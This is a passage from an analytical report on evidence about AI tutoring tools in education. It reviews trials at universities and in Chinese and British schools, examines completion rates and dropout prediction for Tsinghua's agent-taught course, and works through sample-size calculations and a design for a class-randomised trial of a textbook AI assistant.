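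The trial has several limits. Most of the courses were in applied mathematics, data analysis and similar fields. Few classes used their tools for a second or third time, so the gain might fade or grow with repeated use. The researchers couldn't tell which kinds of tool worked because there were so many kinds in so few classes. They also left out ten class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term) because students could have used AI in the exams. This was sensible, but they hadn't planned it in advance.

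Another reason for caution is that the instructors had volunteered, knew which group they were in and could build tools around their own exams. One tool, for instance, used new practice questions to cover the concepts that the exam tested. Such a tool may raise scores on that exam more than it improves general understanding.

Seventeen of the 19 universities are in the United States, one is in India and one is in Hong Kong. None is in mainland China. One researcher also has a post at Fudan University in Shanghai, but Fudan did not take part in the trial.

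### Why the two results differ

Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both studies, so the different results don't reflect a dispute between opposing groups of researchers. The tools' design probably explains part of the difference. Most of the university instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they saw an answer, whereas GPT Base let pupils skip that step. But this can't explain all of it, because GPT Tutor also held back answers and produced no gain. The university tools also followed one instructor's course closely, and students had them for a whole term.

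The comparison groups differed too. In Turkey, the comparison pupils practised without AI, while students in the university trial's waiting classes could presumably still use ChatGPT or other chatbots on their own. The university trial therefore measured what a purpose-built tool adds when students already have AI. If unguided chatbots do harm learning, some of the gain may have come from drawing students away from them, and students with the tools might have learned no more than students with no AI at all.

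Li and colleagues attribute their result to the freedom they gave instructors, which they contrast with tools that researchers impose. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. No class in their trial received a centrally designed tool, so the result is not evidence against the national education models that China's ministry is planning. The result does give schools a reason to let teachers adapt those models to their own lessons.

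A smaller British trial of a model trained for teaching also had a good result. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and the mathematics platform Eedi describe chat tutoring for 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Pupils tutored by the model under human supervision solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils tutored by humans alone. Both groups had a person involved, so the trial does not show what happens when pupils use the model unsupervised. Google and Eedi were also testing their own products.

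How pupils use a tool also matters. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University, describes two five-week randomised trials in high school physics that focused on how pupils used AI feedback. Any trial should record whether pupils try a problem before asking for help, because an average effect of zero could result from a gain for those who try first and a loss for those who don't.

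### Who finished Tsinghua's agent-taught course

Most of the Chinese research on smart MOOCs concerns MAIC, Tsinghua's system in which AI agents give the lectures and play classmates. *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 312 students enrolled in an introductory AI course and 110 finished it, a completion rate of 35%. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* reports the same 110 finishers but out of 186 participants, which gives 59%. The other 126 students probably enrolled and never started. Universities that publish a completion rate should therefore state which students they counted.

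Of the 76 participants who dropped out, 56 left before completing two of the six chapters. Help offered halfway through the course would come too late for most of them.

The agents may not explain why these rates compare well with those of ordinary MOOCs, where dropout can exceed 95%. The participants were research volunteers at a leading university, and they might have finished a course of ordinary videos just as often. Finding out how many students stayed because of the agents would require a similar group taking such a course.

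Hao and colleagues sorted the 110 finishers into three groups by how they behaved. The 63 "active questioners" sent an average of 31 messages each, about two-thirds of which were questions. The 33 "responsive navigators" sent almost as many, but around half of their messages were unrelated to the content, such as a request to the AI teacher for lunch recommendations. The 14 "silent listeners" sent no messages.

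The three groups did about equally well in the final exam after the researchers adjusted for pre-test scores. This suggests that a student can learn by listening, and that teachers shouldn't treat silence as failure. The evidence is weak, though, because the analysis covered only 76 students and could easily have missed a real difference. The analysis also excluded students who had dropped out. If quiet students who understood little had already left, the quiet ones who remained would look better than quiet students in general.

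Among all 186 participants, those who sent more and longer messages tended to complete more chapters. Motivated students probably do both, so requiring everyone to send ten messages might only increase the number of messages.

### Predicting dropout and sending reminders

Researchers in the dropout study trained a model on the students' conversations to predict who would leave. At best, it was right in 95.4% of test cases. The published figures imply that about 37% of those cases were dropouts, so always predicting "will stay" would have been right about 63% of the time. General language models that had not been trained on earlier students' records were right 66% to 78% of the time. Accuracy for a new course would probably be closer to that range, because there are no records from earlier students to train on.

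Even for an established course, 95.4% may be too high. The researchers made 1,201 cases from 186 students' records by varying which chapters came before and after the prediction. If cases from the same student were in both the training and the test data, the model may have scored well partly because it had been trained on that student's records.

In the following semester, the team used its predictions to send personalised emails that reminded students of earlier discussions. Students logged in 14 times in the three days before the emails and 25 times in the three days after. Eight of the 17 students who logged in afterwards had received an email, and they had been away for almost 53 days on average. The emails may well have brought some of them back, but a weekend had also begun, and some might have returned anyway. Logging in also doesn't show that a student finished a chapter.

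The university could easily test whether the email works by sending it to a random half of the students at risk and comparing how many in each half complete another chapter. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 students in each half. Emails cost almost nothing, so a platform with several thousand students could run this test every term.

### The MAIC trial with a comparison group

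In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared MAIC with other ways of teaching. They randomly assigned 140 undergraduates in Beijing to a live lecture, a MOOC with a separate chatbot, or an AI teacher they could interrupt with questions. All three groups had the same slides and script, and the AI teacher spoke with a copy of the human lecturer's voice.

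Students with the AI teacher scored 12.8 percentage points higher than those in the live lecture, or about two more correct answers out of 16. They also spent roughly half an hour less on the material. Students took the test immediately after the lesson, so it did not measure what they would remember a month later. The researchers removed 15 students for giving nearly identical answers throughout the questionnaires, which left 125. They should have kept those students in the comparison of test scores, because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less alike.

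The paper is inconsistent about the MOOC group. According to the text, the AI teacher's students beat the MOOC students by 11.2 points, but in the results table that figure is the MOOC students' lead over the live-lecture students, which would put the AI teacher's students only 1.6 points ahead of the MOOC students. The table is probably right, because in their discussion Qin and colleagues claim better learning only in comparison with the human teacher.

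The difference matters to a university choosing between the two kinds of smart MOOC. If the table is right, a video course with a chatbot taught this material about as well as an AI lecturer. By the earlier estimate, its AI would cost about a fifteenth as much per learner.

### Trials in Chinese schools

The most relevant school trial is *Putting AI to the Test*, in which Ma, Feng and colleagues tested adaptive, AI-driven practice software in rural China. Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, a research database, lists it as a December 2026 article in the journal *Economics of Education Review*. The software did not significantly improve pupils' achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a trivial gain. This held for easy and hard questions, and for weak and strong pupils. For pupils in the middle third, the AI version may have been less effective than software that gave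 everyone the same exercises.

This shifts the burden of proof to suppliers of adaptive software, though it doesn't show that all such software fails. The April 2026 plan promotes learning paths that adapt to each student, and a supplier that offers them should be able to show that students learn more with them than with a fixed set of good exercises.

More results from China should come from a trial in three counties of Shaanxi province, led by a researcher at Peking University and publicly registered as *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025). It covers homework help from AI and guidance from parents, and was due to end in July 2026. The team planned to compare effects by pupils' starting level, their parents' education, and whether they live in the countryside or a town. The team does not seem to have published results yet, and no one seems to have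 published a randomised trial of a digital textbook in Chinese schools. The closest evidence is Google's trial of an AI-enhanced chapter with 60 students outside China.

The ministry is running a much larger study. Chen Quan reported that at the April 2026 press conference, Zhou Dawang described long-term surveys tracking about 100,000 people to assess how AI affects traditional teaching. As of early December, the ministry does not seem to have published any results, or the questions and tests it uses.

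A survey of this size could show how AI use is spreading and which pupils are falling behind, but it could not easily show why. Schools that adopt AI early may also have more money, newer equipment or more ambitious head teachers, and following 100,000 people for years does not remove those differences. The ministry could cheaply solve much of this problem by randomly choosing which schools in the survey receive a new tool first.

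### How many classes a trial needs

Suppose a city wants to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, or three marks on a test with a standard deviation of 15. If it could treat every pupil as a separate case, the number in each group would be:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. If the effect were half as large, at 0.1, the number needed would quadruple to 1,568.

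Pupils in the same class are not separate cases, however, because they share a teacher, a timetable and often a similar starting level. If a trial gives the AI system to whole classes, one excellent teacher can raise 45 scores at once. The within-class correlation measures how much alike classmates' scores are. At 0.2, a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes. For classes of 45, the required number of pupils increases by a factor of:

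1 + (45 − 1) × 0.2 = 9.8

The city would then need about 3,840 pupils in each group, or 86 classes, for a total of 172 classes and 7,740 pupils. By the same calculation, a survey of 100,000 pupils in such classes would give about as much information as a survey of 10,200 pupils sampled independently.

Larger classes would hardly reduce the number of classes needed. Even with thousands of pupils in each class, the city would still need 79 classes per group, because the differences between classes would remain. Where schools group pupils by ability, the correlation within classes could be higher, and at 0.3 the city would need 124 classes per group.

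A pre-test lowers the number dramatically, because it shows which classes and pupils were already ahead. The number of classes per group becomes:

392 × [0.2 × (1 − A) + 0.8 × (1 − B) / 45]

A is the share of the differences between classes that the pre-test explains, and B is the share of the differences between pupils in the same class that it explains.

| Pre-test | A | B | Classes per group |
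|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Fairly good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43 |
| Good, especially for class averages | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 |

The last row is realistic if the pre-test resembles the final test and pupils take it shortly before the trial. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reanalyses an algebra trial in which scores on a similar earlier exam strongly predicted final scores. Adding a language model's predictions of which pupils would do better made almost no practical difference to precision. A 40-minute paper test is therefore more useful than a sophisticated forecast.

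The trial by Li and colleagues, which had only 44 class-terms in its main analysis of learning, used earlier exam scores for the same purpose. Even so, a trial with the same precision would detect a true gain of 0.2 less than half the time.

A single school has too few classes to test whether these tools help students learn more. With five classes in each group and no pre-test, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations, far more than any of the tools is likely to produce. A very good pre-test would lower this to about 0.45. Schools should join a trial across a district or city.

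### Assigning pupils instead of classes

If pupils use a tool on their own, the trial can assign it pupil by pupil, which avoids most of the problem with assigning whole classes. Without a pre-test, the trial would need 784 pupils, who would fill only 18 classes.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes trials of this kind in English secondary schools, with an AI tutor called Medly. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 took a 30-minute test, and software then randomly assigned each of them to a group. For four weeks, the comparison group could not open Medly's material on the topic. Ordinary science teachers ran the trials, and the software also handled the statistics.

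Classmates share things, which weakens this design. If a quarter of the comparison pupils borrow a friend's account, a true gain of 0.2 shows up as about 0.15, and the trial needs almost 700 pupils per group instead of 392. Assigning individual pupils also makes no sense for human–machine teaching, because a teacher who sees the class's mistakes on a dashboard will change the lesson for everyone. This design suits a revision tool, but an AI system that shapes the whole lesson needs a trial that assigns whole classes.

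### A trial of the equations chapter

For example, to test the AI assistant in the digital textbook's chapter on linear equations, the city could recruit 44 first-year classes, four more than the 40 in the last row of the table, in case some withdraw. All pupils would take a paper test on fractions, negative numbers and simple expressions. The organisers would then rank the classes by average score, pair adjacent classes, and toss a coin to decide which class in each pair gets the assistant.

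The city has to decide what the comparison class gets. If that class uses the same digital chapter with the assistant switched off, the trial measures the assistant's effect. If it uses only the printed book, the trial measures the combined effect of all the digital features, and a gain might come entirely from the automatically marked exercises. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial at ten high schools in Taipei that also isolated one feature. All 1,047 students had the same lessons and chatbot, and only the order of the practice problems differed. They took the final exam in person without devices.

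The comparison group could also receive something else the money would buy. *What's Old Is New* reports a randomised experiment in which small-group tutorials with a human tutor raised exam grades in a university probability course. If an AI assistant costs as much as a weekly session with a tutor for the weakest pupils, the city should compare the two.

Many teachers in China have two parallel classes. If only one of a teacher's classes gets the assistant, as Li and colleagues arranged when an instructor had two classes in the trial, differences in skill between teachers don't affect the comparison. But the teacher may carry ideas from one class to the other, which would make the assistant's effect look smaller. The organisers could ask teachers to keep a short record of what they changed.

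When the chapter ends, all classes take the same paper test on the same day. Someone other than the supplier has to write it. Chen et al. (2026), in *Learning with Machines*, chose a standardised exam, which is also written independently of the supplier, as the main measure for their planned trial in rural middle schools. Teachers from other schools mark the papers without knowing which classes had the assistant. A shorter test six weeks later shows whether any gain has lasted.

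The analysis counts every pupil in the group their class was assigned to by coin toss, even those who never opened the assistant. If the city counted only regular users, it would compare keen pupils with everyone else. The city should also report how many pupils in each group missed the final test, because the assistant can appear to raise the average if struggling pupils who had it miss the test. After the final test, the comparison classes can have the assistant too.

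The organisers should write down the main measure and the smallest worthwhile gain before anyone sees the results. Suppose they choose 0.1 standard deviations. If the trial finds a gain of 0.02 with a range from −0.04 to 0.08, the city can stop paying for the assistant, because the whole range is below 0.1. If the range is instead −0.18 to 0.22, the trial was too small to show whether the gain is worthwhile, and neither the supplier nor its critics could cite it as proof.
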